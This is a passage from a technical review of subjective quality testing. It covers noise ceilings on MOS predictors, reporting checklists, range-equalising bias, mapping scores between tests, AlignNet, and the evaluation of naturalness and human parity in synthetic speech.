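Nawała and colleagues applied the check to 21 experiments with 98,282 ratings of speech, images and video. At α = 0.2, it flagged four experiments. The researchers had expected problems in three of these, because the material was unusual or the procedure loose. The fourth came from one laboratory in the six-laboratory experiment on viewing environments, where three raters had correlations of only 0.49 to 0.64 with the general opinion. About one false alarm would be expected in 21 experiments, so chance does not easily explain four. But the evidence against any single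 experiment is modest, because even the lowest of the four p-values, 0.0026, is just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0024.

The check can't distinguish errors from real differences in taste. The image that divided its raters had one of the lowest p-values in its experiment, and Nawała and colleagues advise against simply deleting such stimuli. The check would also miss a mistake that everyone made, because the ratings could still form a regular pattern.

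### The limit that noise sets on prediction

Software that predicts a MOS cannot be expected to correlate perfectly with human scores, because those scores contain random error. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, calculated how high the correlation can go.

They imagine a predictor that knows every clip's true quality, which they define as the mean of an unlimited number of ratings. If n people rate each clip, the variance of the MOSs is the variance of the true qualities plus a share of the vote variance, which is the average variance of the ratings of a single clip:

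variance of MOSs = variance of true quality + vote variance / n

Even the perfect predictor therefore has a correlation of only

highest correlation = √(variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + vote variance / n))

Suppose the true qualities have a variance of 0.54 and the vote variance is 0.8:

| Votes per clip | Highest expected correlation | Lowest expected root-mean-square error |
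|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The last column is √(vote variance / n). A predictor with a correlation of 0.84 could improve very little with four votes per clip, but a lot with 32. The ceiling also rises when the analyst averages over many clips of each system, so a predictor can have a much higher correlation for systems than for single clips.

Nobody knows the true qualities, but the analyst can estimate their variance by subtracting the vote variance divided by n from the variance of the MOSs. Many public data sets contain only the MOSs. For these, Pieper and Voran estimate the vote variance with a binomial model. Each rating works like four tosses of a biased coin, and the score is one plus the number of heads. For a clip with true quality Y, the chance of heads is (Y − 1) / 4, which gives these shares of ratings:

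| True quality | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5% | 21% | 42% | 32% |

The variance of the ratings is (Y − 1)(5 − Y) / 4. This is the SOS hypothesis with a = 0.25, close to the median of 0.24 that Hoßfeld and colleagues found in 28 sets of ratings.

Pieper and Voran compared the model with 18 tests that included vote variances. It overestimated the variance in 17 of them, perhaps because raters save "bad" and "excellent" for extreme cases. This changed the ceiling by only 0.021 at most. Four other data sets had no vote variances. For one of these, VCC18, a collection of converted voices with four votes per clip, the model gives a ceiling of 0.85, while using the average vote variance from the 18 tests, 0.64, gives 0.89.

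A predictor can exceed the ceiling by luck, or on its training data, where it can learn the random errors. The formula also sets the ceiling slightly too low when the same people rate every clip. Their average bias shifts all the MOSs equally and so does not affect the correlation, but it still counts towards the vote variance. With four raters and a bias variance of 0.12, the ceiling in the example would be 0.87 instead of 0.85.

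### What a report has to state

Readers can judge these calculations only if researchers describe their tests. Kirkland and colleagues found that many don't describe their scales and instructions. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) examined 80 papers from Interspeech 2022 and found that they also lacked thorough information on how researchers recruited, screened and paid raters, where the raters came from and what languages they spoke.

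P.910 makes reporting mandatory, and its 2023 edition divides the required information into test design, testing and data analysis. P.800.2 has separate rules for reporting scores from people and scores from software. According to Fora Soft's summary, P.800.2 requires a report to cover at least the method, the scale, the raters and the test conditions.

The checklist below combines these requirements with two other lists. The environmental details come from Pinson and Janowski's account of P.913, which is now part of P.910, and several other items come from Cooper and colleagues' guidelines for speech synthesis. Pieper and Voran would add the individual ratings, or at least each clip's variance, so that others can calculate the ceiling on their predictors' performance.

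| Topic | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Source clips and processing conditions | P.910 |
| Method | Test method and rating scale | P.910, P.800.2 |
| Question | Exact question, range of the scale and steps between answers | Cooper and colleagues |
| Raters | Who they were, how many took part and how the experimenter screened them | P.910, P.800.2, Cooper and colleagues |
| Amount of data | Clips per system and ratings per clip | Cooper and colleagues |
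| Environment | Photograph, controlled or public setting, noise, light level, viewing distance, screen, audio system and loudspeaker positions | P.913 |
| Analysis | How the analyst calculated the scores, and which statistical test they used | P.910, Cooper and colleagues |
| Origin of the score | Human raters, or a named prediction model | P.800.2, Cooper and colleagues |

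## Comparing scores from different tests

Even a fully reported score may not be comparable with one from another test. Suppose the company's best codec has a MOS of 4.0, and a competitor advertises a codec that also scored 4.0 in its own test. The competitor's raters may have been more generous, used poorer headphones or heard much worse codecs in the same session. Pinson and Wolf's *An objective method for combining multiple subjective data sets* lists differences between laboratories: the rating scale and its wording, and the viewers' expertise, culture and surroundings.

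Some of these differences can be large. In one MTurk speech test, online raters scored the same recordings about half a point higher than laboratory listeners had. ITU's Recommendation P.1401, a guide to checking quality models against human ratings, groups the causes under four headings, which Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models*, summarise:

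| Cause | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Rating noise | The same person may score the same clip differently on another occasion |
| Order | A mediocre clip tends to score higher after poor clips and lower after good ones |
| Corpus effect | Raters adapt the scale to the quality in the test, and score rare distortions lower than common ones |
| Long-term influences | Culture, language and experience with technology affect what people call "good" |

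Using more raters reduces the noise, and randomizing the presentation order spreads order effects across the test conditions. Neither removes the corpus effect, which ITU considers the largest of the four sources of variation. ITU recommends comparing scores only within the same test.

### How the range of quality shifts scores

Raters tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever the range of quality in the test. This range-equalising bias is a large part of the corpus effect. CCITT warned in a supplement to its 1988 standards, published in ITU's *Telephone Transmission Quality* (1989), that the range of quality in a test shifts listeners' standards. For example, a clean recording limited to the frequency range of old telephones scores higher among similar recordings than in a test that also includes recordings with a wider frequency range.

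Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias by removing the worst systems from a test in steps. In the original test, 304 listeners rated samples from 187 systems, which spanned more than a decade of speech synthesis and voice conversion and included natural speech for reference. Cooper and Yamagishi ranked the systems by MOS and kept roughly the best half, four times in a row. They then ran a new test on each of these four smaller sets, with 200 native English speakers in total, none of whom took part twice.

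The table shows the largest drop in any system's MOS compared with the original test. The last two columns cover only the top 11 systems, which form 55 pairs:

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop in MOS | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Correlation with original MOSs of the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.85 |
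| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.42 |

The 1.28-point drop was for a 2011 system that ranked last among the final 11. Nobody had given any sample from these 11 systems a 1 in the original test, but many listeners did in the last one. Listeners in the last test still chose high scores more often than low ones, even though they had not heard the poorer systems, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

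Stricter listeners in the new test cannot explain the drops, because they would have lowered every system's score. Several of the best systems kept their scores or improved, and the largest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. Luck in the original test cannot explain the largest drop either, because with 304 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.8, a system's MOS has a standard error of only about 0.05.

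The increase from 2 to 25 significant pairs is harder to interpret. The last two tests had more ratings per system than the original, which makes differences easier to detect, but the test with 93 systems already separated 11 pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system. In the final test, 24 people rated each system 16 times, so individual tastes counted for more than in the original, where each person rated each system once. A narrower range seems to make small differences easier to detect, but the exact count of 25 is less certain.

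The correlations may have fallen without listeners changing their minds about which systems were better. Some systems swapped places, but the two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order. A narrow range of quality also lowers correlations by itself. For two equally noisy tests of the same clips, the expected correlation is the square of Pieper and Voran's ceiling for predictors. With 24 ratings per clip and a vote variance of 0.8, it is 0.97 if the true qualities have a standard deviation of 1.0, but only 0.55 if their standard deviation is 0.2.

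Scores for individual recordings varied between tests even more than scores for whole systems. *AlignNet* (Pieper and Voran, 2024) reports that one synthetic recording's scores ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 across the five tests. The scores of 41% of the recordings in one test changed by more than a point when listeners rated them in another. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each recording had only 4 to 12 ratings per test.

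Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to distinguish similar systems to keep the range of quality in the test narrow. However, a good system may then get a low score merely because it is the worst in the test. Readers may also mistake a small difference for a large one, because the narrow range magnifies it.

### Old systems beside new ones

Range-equalising bias also makes progress hard to track over time, because researchers usually compare a new system with other recent ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) revisited the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a text-to-speech competition. They tested the best system from each older technology alongside four modern systems based on neural networks. The older systems scored a point lower than in 2013.

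Cooper and Yamagishi reported that the older systems stayed in the same order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared, apparently because including better systems had compressed the older systems' scores into a smaller part of the scale. The modern systems sounded more natural than the older ones, though still less natural than a human voice. A reader who compared a modern system's new MOS with an older system's 2013 MOS would therefore have underestimated the improvement by about a point.

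Le Maguer, King and Harte later published four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 test. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from ADAPT, the research centre where two of them work, reports that adding either better or worse systems affected the scores. They conclude that a MOS behaves like a relative score, though researchers use it as an absolute one, and suggest using MUSHRA until someone develops a better method.

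MUSHRA only partly solves the problem. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which MUSHRA scores shifted when researchers changed the balance between good and bad samples, even though they kept the anchors constant.

Published MOS values for Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google, fell from 4.53, reported by its developers in 2018, to 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing these figures directly is "not at all valid". The studies used different listeners, sentences, training data, configurations and steps on the rating scale. Some also used a different vocoder, the component that produces the final sound. The decline may reflect range-equalising bias, since later studies compared Tacotron 2 with better systems, but listeners' expectations may also have risen.

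### What laboratories agree on

Laboratories that test the same stimuli rarely contradict each other about which is better. In *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, Pinson examined 88 comparisons between two laboratories. For each pair of stimuli, she used a t-test to check whether each laboratory had found a significant difference. There were four possible outcomes: the laboratories agreed on which stimulus was better, they disagreed on which was better, only one found a significant difference, or neither did.

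On average, they reached opposite significant conclusions about 0.15% of pairs. Pinson recommends investigating any rate above 0.31%, and considers a rate above 1.0% a sign that the method, equipment, procedure or raters differed. The rate reached 1.82% in one comparison, from a television test in which viewers wrote their scores on paper and sometimes swapped the scores of two videos. The laboratories had also implemented the method differently.

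The average is so low partly because both results have to be significant. If two clips were equally good, the probability of opposite significant results would be 2 × 0.025² = 0.125%. The observed rate is close to this, which suggests there is little real disagreement about clear differences. But it provides no evidence about pairs that are too similar for either laboratory to separate.

It is much more common for only one of the laboratories to find a significant result. Pinson sets the upper limit for this at 31% of pairs in tests with a wide range of quality. A competitor that fails to reproduce the company's significant result has therefore not necessarily contradicted it. An earlier NTIA analysis found that a narrow range of quality led to more inconclusive results but not to more reversals.

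The scores themselves are less stable than the rankings. Pérez and colleagues compared laboratories in three video experiments. The figures are medians over pairs of laboratories, except in the last row, which compares only two:

| Experiment | Correlation | Typical difference in MOS | Clips within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-definition television | 0.969 | 0.43 | 71% |
| Audiovisual clips in six laboratories | 0.965 | 0.35 | 83% |
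| Short videos of the Everglades | 0.960 | 0.30 | 93% |

The experiment with the highest correlation had the largest differences in MOS, which is possible because correlation ignores constant shifts.

Pinson concludes that the order of the stimuli and the relative distances between them should be repeatable, but not the absolute scores. A fixed threshold is therefore risky. If a contract requires a MOS of at least 4.0, a codec could pass in one laboratory and fail in another even though both laboratories rank it the same.

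These results are compatible with the large shifts that Cooper and Yamagishi found. Pinson's laboratories used the same stimuli, so their raters all judged the same range of quality, whereas Cooper and Yamagishi deliberately changed the range. Her evidence also comes mostly from images and video. Speech laboratories usually record sentences in their own language, and in the earlier NTIA analysis only one speech experiment used the same files in two laboratories.

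Different equipment can also change scores without changing the ranking. In one experiment that Pinson examined, people rated photographs from consumer cameras on two identical monitors, one set to high definition and the other to 4K. The two sets of ratings almost never contradicted each other. The 4K setting raised the MOS by about 0.2 for photographs that scored above 3.0, but made no difference to the poorer ones. Subtracting 0.2 from every 4K score would therefore make the scores of the poorer photographs less comparable.

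### Anchors and shared stimuli

The most reliable way to compare two systems is to test them together, as Le Maguer and colleagues did. If that is impossible, the experimenter can include some of the same stimuli in both tests and measure how their scores differ between the two. Mittag and colleagues say that such shared conditions typically make up about 20% of a test and cover the whole range of quality.

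In one project by the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an international group that evaluates quality models, five laboratories each tested 184 high-definition videos, 24 of which also appeared in the other laboratories' tests. *Techniques for Evaluating Objective Video Quality Models Using Overlapping Subjective Data Sets* (Pinson and Wolf, 2008) demonstrates the use of such overlaps on data from an earlier VQEG project.

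Speech laboratories used to include the modulated noise reference unit for the same purpose, but this is no longer common. Pieper and Voran think this is probably because its noise sounds very different from the faults of current systems. Any reference condition also takes up part of a test that could be used to test another system or collect more ratings.

Shared stimuli can also conflict with the advice to keep the range of quality narrow. If the company compares four excellent codecs, anchors that cover the whole range will include bad recordings. Raters may then reserve the lower half of the scale for these and give all four codecs nearly the same score. This makes the scores easier to compare with those from other tests, but less likely to show which codec is best.

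Some analysts normalise each test, for example by subtracting its mean. Mittag and colleagues warn that this can increase the bias when tests contain different ranges of quality. Suppose one test contains codecs with true qualities of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and another contains codecs with true qualities of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Subtracting the means turns both sets into −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the best codec in the first test appears as good as the best in the second.

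### Mapping one test onto another

With shared stimuli, an analyst can convert scores from one test to the scale of another. Suppose three clips appear in both test A and test B:

| Shared clip | MOS in test A | MOS in test B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Middling | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Good | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Each step of 1.0 in A corresponds to a step of 1.4 in B. Raters in B spread the clips further apart, perhaps because they heard fewer extremes. The three points lie on a straight line:

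score in A = 2.0 + (score in B − 1.5) / 1.4

A codec that scored 3.6 in B would therefore have scored about

2.0 + (3.6 − 1.5) / 1.4 = 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5

in A. Differences between codecs shrink too, so an advantage of 0.5 in B corresponds to about 0.36 in A. Subtracting a constant could not correct both ends, because the poor clip scored lower in B and the good clip scored higher.

The analyst chooses the line that minimises the squared errors, because real scores don't lie exactly on a line. With only three clips, one unlucky score can change the result. If the good clip had scored 4.0 instead of 4.3 in B, the line would convert a 3.6 to about 3.6 instead of 3.5. This method also treats the scores in B as exact. Random errors in them make the line too flat, which pulls converted scores towards the middle.

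The conversion adds uncertainty because the slope and position of the line are also estimates. If the codec's confidence interval in B is ±0.34, dividing by 1.4 gives ±0.24 on A's scale, but the true interval is wider. The analyst can estimate the combined uncertainty with the cluster bootstrap, repeating the whole conversion for each random draw of raters.

A straight line cannot represent a shift that affects only good photographs, like the one between the two monitor settings. P.1401 describes a more flexible curve for matching the output of quality models to the MOSs from a test, and analysts can use the same kind of curve to match two tests:

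score in A = a + b × B + c × B² + d × B³

Here B is the score in test B, and the four coefficients are chosen to fit the shared clips. The curve must be monotonic, meaning a higher score in B never converts to a lower score in A. Otherwise, random errors could bend the curve enough to reverse the ranking of some codecs.

A cubic curve has four coefficients, so three shared clips cannot determine it. Four could, but the curve would then reproduce every random error in their scores. The analyst needs many more clips than coefficients, spread over the whole range, and can test the curve on shared clips left out of the fit.

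### When a mapping fails

A mapping is unreliable outside the range of the shared clips, which in the example runs only from 1.5 to 4.3 in B. Extending the line to the top of B's scale gives 4.5 in A, so no codec in B could receive a converted score above 4.5, however good it is. Conversely, a clip that scored 4.8 in A would get an impossible 5.4 in B.

A mapping also cannot recover differences that a test did not detect, for instance because nearly all raters in test B gave both codecs a 5.

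The shared clips' scores must also shift between tests in the same way as those of the systems of interest. Suppose a muffled telephone recording and a noisy recording with fuller sound both score 3.0 in B. In A, where most other recordings are muffled too, the telephone recording scores 3.6 and the noisy one still scores 3.0. No single curve can convert 3.0 into both values. Headphones that hide one kind of fault, or listeners who notice errors only in their own language, can cause the same problem. The correction that Pérez and colleagues based on ten sports clips failed in a similar way, because the other videos' scores had not shifted with those of the sports clips.

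If raters judged naturalness in one test and overall quality in the other, a curve may fit the shared clips well on average and still be wrong for a particular system. Before using the curve to convert scores, the analyst should therefore plot the shared clips and check whether those with any one type of fault lie consistently above or below it.

### Learning the alignment from the data

Developers who train software to predict MOSs often combine dozens of old tests that have no stimuli in common. If similar recordings have different scores in different tests, the software tends to learn an average that fits none of them. Mittag and colleagues therefore let the software estimate a straight line for each data set during training. Its error for a recording is

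(actual MOS − (b₀ + b₁ × predicted quality))²

where b₀ and b₁ describe how that data set's scores are shifted and stretched. The software first learns to predict quality roughly. After each further pass through the data, the algorithm fits a new line for each data set and uses it in the next pass, so that the software is not penalised for differences between tests.

In a simulation with noisy speech, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.95 when the training data had no bias. Deliberately extreme biases lowered the correlation to 0.77, and the correction raised it to 0.93. But if every data set has an adjustable line, nothing fixes the overall scale, so the software may rank the recordings well while all its predictions are too high or too low. Mittag and colleagues prevent this by leaving one trusted data set unadjusted.

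Pieper and Voran's AlignNet replaces the straight lines with curves that a small neural network learns. It has two parts:

1. A large network analyses the recording and estimates its quality on a common scale.
2. A small network receives this estimate, together with a label for the data set, and converts it to the score expected in that test.

The second network must leave the estimate unchanged for one reference data set, which makes that data set's scale the common scale. Training begins with that data set alone. When the other data sets are added, the first network stays fixed for one pass so that the second can learn the differences between tests. The second network has only about 1,100 adjustable numbers, compared with 1.2 million in the first.

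Pieper and Voran tried the method on 13 data sets with more than 300 hours of speech in English, Spanish and Chinese. These are the correlations between predictions and actual scores for recordings that the software had not seen in training:

| Training method | Nine smaller data sets | Four larger data sets |
|---|---|---|
| All data sets together | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| With Mittag and colleagues' lines | 0.83 | 0.94 |
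| Training on one data set first, then on all | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Training on one first, with AlignNet | 0.87 | 0.94 |

AlignNet helped most with the smaller data sets. With the larger ones, training on one data set first was enough to reach the same overall correlation. AlignNet also has some advantage in the overall figures because it is given the data set each recording comes from and can learn that data set's average score. But it also improved correlations within individual data sets. For readings from novels in the 2008 Blizzard Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.62 with ordinary training to 0.72 with training on one data set first, and to 0.81 with AlignNet.

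AlignNet has no curve for a test that was not in its training data, so it can score new recordings only on the scales of the tests it was trained on. Pieper and Voran had not yet studied how well it works with unseen data sets. The method also depends on the first network scoring different kinds of speech consistently. If one data set contains only noisy telephone calls and another only synthetic voices, an error in how the network scores one kind relative to the other can look like a difference between the raters. A company with two finished tests could check for this by having one new group of people rate a few recordings from each.

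## Rating generated speech, images and video

Raters should also be asked different questions about a noisy telephone call than about a synthetic voice. A telephone call has an original, the speech that went into the microphone, and quality means how little the network has damaged it. A compressed film also has an original, and its quality means how little the compression has damaged it. DCR, CCR, ACR-HR and MUSHRA all need this original as a reference.

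A program that reads a text aloud, or draws a picture from a written request (a prompt), has no original to work from. A researcher can pay an actor to read the text, but the recording is only one of many good readings. Cooper calls this the "one-to-many problem" in a 2025 overview, *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*. A synthetic voice that pauses in a different place from the actor, or stresses another word, is not necessarily wrong, but software that measures the distance between the two recordings would count the difference as damage.

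Generated media can also have the wrong content without sounding or looking damaged. A synthetic voice may clearly say "fifty milligrams" where the text has "fifteen". Listeners who cannot see the text cannot notice the error, and may give the voice a 5.

Many generators also produce a different output on each attempt, so the choice of stimuli matters more than it does for a codec. If the quality of outputs for one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer generates four and submits the best, that output will on average be about half a point better than what users typically get. Experimenters can avoid this bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance and choosing among the outputs at random.

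### From quality to naturalness

The ITU wrote *Recommendation P.85* (1994), which is still in force, for synthetic speech from "speech voice output devices" in automated telephone services such as weather forecasts and mail order. Listeners hear a message and answer questions about its content before rating the speech on one or more scales. The questions make people listen for the content, as a caller would, and can reveal a voice that sounds pleasant but is hard to follow.

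Developers of synthetic voices more often use the ACR procedure from P.800 and change the question. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) is typical. Its test of the speech generator Bark followed P.800 except in the instructions, where the question was "How natural does the speech sample sound?" The rating combines signal quality, noise and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech). Listeners judged three samples of each sentence from each model, and a second test measured how well the speech suited its context.

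Kirkland and colleagues found that the same voices can score differently for naturalness and for quality. "Natural" can also mean several things. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test plan for synthetic speech in Pashto, defines it as resemblance to a native speaker and tells listeners to ignore wrong words and mispronunciations. The plan covers intelligibility separately. Separating the two makes sense, but listeners may find the instruction hard to follow, because a mispronounced word is one of the clearest signs that a speaker is not native.

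Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, measured how much the definition matters. They took recordings of five English sentences by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans, and removed noise with software. Three other programs then analysed each recording and rebuilt it, which added different amounts of distortion. This produced 480 stimuli. The researchers recruited 320 listeners online, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese, and gave each listener one of four questions. These are the MOSs for the recordings that had not been rebuilt, all of them real human speech:

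| Question | English listeners: American speech | English listeners: Japanese-accented speech | Japanese listeners: American speech | Japanese listeners: Japanese-accented speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How natural? | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| How human-like? | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| How natural as native speech? | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| How natural as non-native speech? | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

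With the plain question, English listeners scored the accented speech 1.53 points lower than the American speech. Asking about human-likeness reduced the gap to 1.06 points. Among Japanese listeners, the gap fell from 0.90 to 0.35 points. The human-likeness question also helped listeners detect real distortion. With it, English listeners scored the accented recordings 0.57 points higher than the versions rebuilt by the program WORLD, which scored lowest, compared with 0.31 points higher with the plain question.

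Onda and colleagues therefore consider human-likeness the more suitable question for accented speech. Only 40 people from each language group answered each question, so small differences between the rows may reflect who took part. The accent gaps are more reliable because the same listeners judged both kinds of speech. No wording of the question removed the gap completely. English listeners gave real people an average of only 2.89 for sounding human.

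### Crowding at the top and claims of human parity

Synthetic voices are now so good that many score near the top of the scale. In *Position*, a paper on responsible evaluation of text-to-speech, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how this ceiling effect hides differences between the best systems.

Ordinal regression, which places cut points between the labels on a continuous scale of impressions, helps to estimate how much the ceiling hides. Suppose the cut points are one unit apart, and raters' impressions of each system scatter with a standard deviation of one unit. Two pairs of systems each differ by half a unit:

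| Position on the scale | MOS of the worse system | MOS of the better system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2.76 | 3.24 | 0.48 |
| Near the top | 4.82 | 4.93 | 0.11 |

The ratings also vary less near the top of the scale, which partly makes up for the smaller difference, but the experimenter would still need about 2.7 times as many ratings to detect it.

Developers often claim human parity when their system's MOS does not differ significantly from that of human recordings. The ceiling makes this result easy to obtain even if listeners could hear a difference. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, a 2025 overview by Bailly, André and colleagues, reports that this happened in the most recent Blizzard Challenge, the text-to-speech competition. Listeners who rated isolated sentences on a single ACR scale could not tell current systems from human recordings, but more detailed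 comparisons of parts of the same sentences revealed weaknesses in the synthetic speech.

A system's score also depends on the other systems in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi's work on range-equalising bias suggests that including poor voices pushes the scores of good ones closer together, so adding several old systems to a test makes a new system more likely to score as well as the recordings. Cooper and colleagues urge caution about claims of equivalence, because direct comparisons and deliberately difficult texts can reveal differences that an ordinary MOS test misses. Such texts might include sentences of different lengths, unusual names or awkward punctuation.

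A system can score higher than a human without sounding more human. In the accent experiment, English listeners rated the WORLD versions of the American recordings 3.69 for naturalness and unprocessed recordings of Japanese speakers 2.75. Any claim that a system matches human speech therefore depends on whose voice it was compared with.

Bailly and colleagues also object to treating a recording as human speech. People normally adapt what they say to the listener's reactions, the noise in the room and the course of the conversation, and they often coordinate it with gestures and glances. A recording of someone reading a sentence has none of this, so a system can match it and still perform poorly in conversation. The comparison is still useful for audiobooks, since the listener would otherwise buy a recording of a person reading aloud. Parity in a well-run test of this kind means the listeners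 rated the system's reading of these texts about as highly as the recordings.

### When a system may be better than the reference

MUSHRA may not avoid the ceiling, even though listeners compare several versions on a scale from 0 to 100, because its rules treat the reference as the best possible version. An analyst normally excludes anyone who rates the hidden copy of the reference below 90 in more than 15% of trials. In a codec test, such listeners have probably failed to recognize the undamaged version, but in a test of synthetic speech they may simply have preferred the program's reading to the actor's.

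*Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil. Each rated 100 sentences in five versions (three text-to-speech systems, an anchor and the hidden human recording), for a total of 246,000 ratings. Each listener used either the standard test or one of three variants. The first variant removed the labelled reference but kept the hidden copy. The second gave listeners a scoresheet for counting errors, such as mispronunciations, unnatural pauses and skipped words, and for rating liveliness, voice quality and rhythm. A formula then calculated the overall score from the scoresheet. The third variant combined both changes.

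The table shows the system with the highest score in each language, VITS for Hindi and StyleTTS 2 for Tamil:

| Version of the test | Hindi: VITS | Hindi: human | Tamil: StyleTTS 2 | Tamil: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 67.7 | 84.2 | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| No labelled reference | 68.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Scoresheet | 75.6 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Both changes | 85.7 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 96.0 |

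In a separate test, 15 listeners per language rated each system against the human recording on a scale from −3 to 3, without knowing which was which. The Tamil system was slightly ahead of the human recording, at 0.24, although it had trailed by 14 points in standard MUSHRA. The Hindi system was slightly behind, at −0.10.

Varadhan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to reference-matching bias, in which listeners give high scores to whatever resembles the labelled recording and mark down readings that are different but equally good. In the Tamil tests, the gap between system and human shrank from 14 points to two when the researchers removed the label, which supports this explanation.

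The Hindi anchor, which was the human recording with its higher frequencies removed, scored 70.8 in the standard test, more than any of the three systems. The researchers explain this, too, by its resemblance to the reference. That explanation fits less well here, because the anchor also beat all three systems, with 71.8, when listeners had no labelled reference to compare it with. Perhaps a slightly muffled human voice sounded more natural than these systems.

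The evidence that the Tamil system surpassed the human reader is also limited. The researchers report an advantage of 0.24 with a confidence interval of ±0.09. With 15 listeners, an interval this narrow would be right only if the listeners' average preferences had a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is very small. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the interval would be ±0.22, barely excluding zero. The human voice also scored higher in all four versions of the MUSHRA test. It is safer to conclude that the two were close and that standard MUSHRA greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

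Listeners agreed more when they used the scoresheet. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Part of the fall in Tamil came from a narrower range of scores, because the gap between the worst system and the human voice shrank from 20 points to 13. That gap hardly changed in Hindi, so the improvement there is more convincing. The scoresheet also helps developers find faults. In Hindi, VITS had almost twice as many sudden changes in loudness as StyleTTS 2, although their overall scores were similar. However, the researchers chose the weights in the formula themselves, and different weights could change the ranking.

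Some researchers also leave out the anchors, but Cooper and colleagues warn that the scores are then as relative as a MOS.

### One score or several

Bailly and colleagues conclude that a single general-purpose score no longer makes sense, because uses of synthetic speech have different and sometimes opposite requirements. A translation service should preserve the speaker's voice, while a service that anonymises recordings should disguise it. An audiobook needs consistent pronunciation of names over many hours and clear transitions between characters. A voice in a live conversation has to start speaking before the whole reply is available, and listeners who rate finished sentences cannot judge whether it starts soon enough. The ITU recommends a one-way delay below 400 milliseconds for telephone conversation, which leaves time to wait for only one or two more words.

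Pine, Lothian and colleagues (2025), in *Practical & Contextual Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, propose that listeners mark where each error occurs in a recording, what type it is and how serious it is for the intended use. In a medical message, "fifty" instead of "fifteen" would count as a severe error, while a slightly flat melody might be a minor one. The same melody might be a major fault in a novel read aloud. The method suits developers who work on languages with few recordings and need to know what to fix. It takes more effort from listeners, who must know the text and understand the intended use.

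Yang and colleagues argue that evaluation should also cover fairness, consent and security. An average score can hide poor quality for speakers of less common language varieties, and a listening test cannot show whether people agreed to let a developer train on their voices. Developers would have to report such facts separately.

In their guidance for reviewers of speech synthesis papers, Cooper and colleagues recommend keeping the MOS but using it more carefully. They accept a basic naturalness test for a general-purpose voice if the same test includes the comparison systems and the researchers analyse why the new system did better. They ask researchers to equalise the volume of all samples and to remember that listeners may prefer a system because they like the speaker. They advise reviewers not to demand a MOS test where it makes little sense, such as for a language with no comparable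 system.

The guidance has four authors, all of whom are also among the 22 who argued against a single score. Both groups want the test to match the claim, and they differ mainly in emphasis. A MOS is still a reasonable way to find out which voice people like best for reading short sentences, but few products need only that.

Separate questions help only if raters understand them in the same way. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, divided naturalness into ten yes-or-no questions. They generated synthetic speech, deliberately added errors to some of it, and had three professional linguists judge every clip. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

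alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce:

| What the linguists judged | Clips | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Stress on the right syllable | 90 | 0.82 |
| Correct speech sounds | 110 | 0.77 |
| Phrase breaks in sensible places | 88 | 0.73 |
| Same speaker throughout | 66 | 0.71 |
| Physically possible for a human voice | 56 | 0.71 |
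| Suitable speed | 128 | 0.71 |
| Emphasis on the right words | 102 | 0.66 |
| Suitable emotion | 46 | 0.60 |
| Suitable intonation | 80 | 0.47 |
| Suitable expressiveness | 94 | 0.46 |

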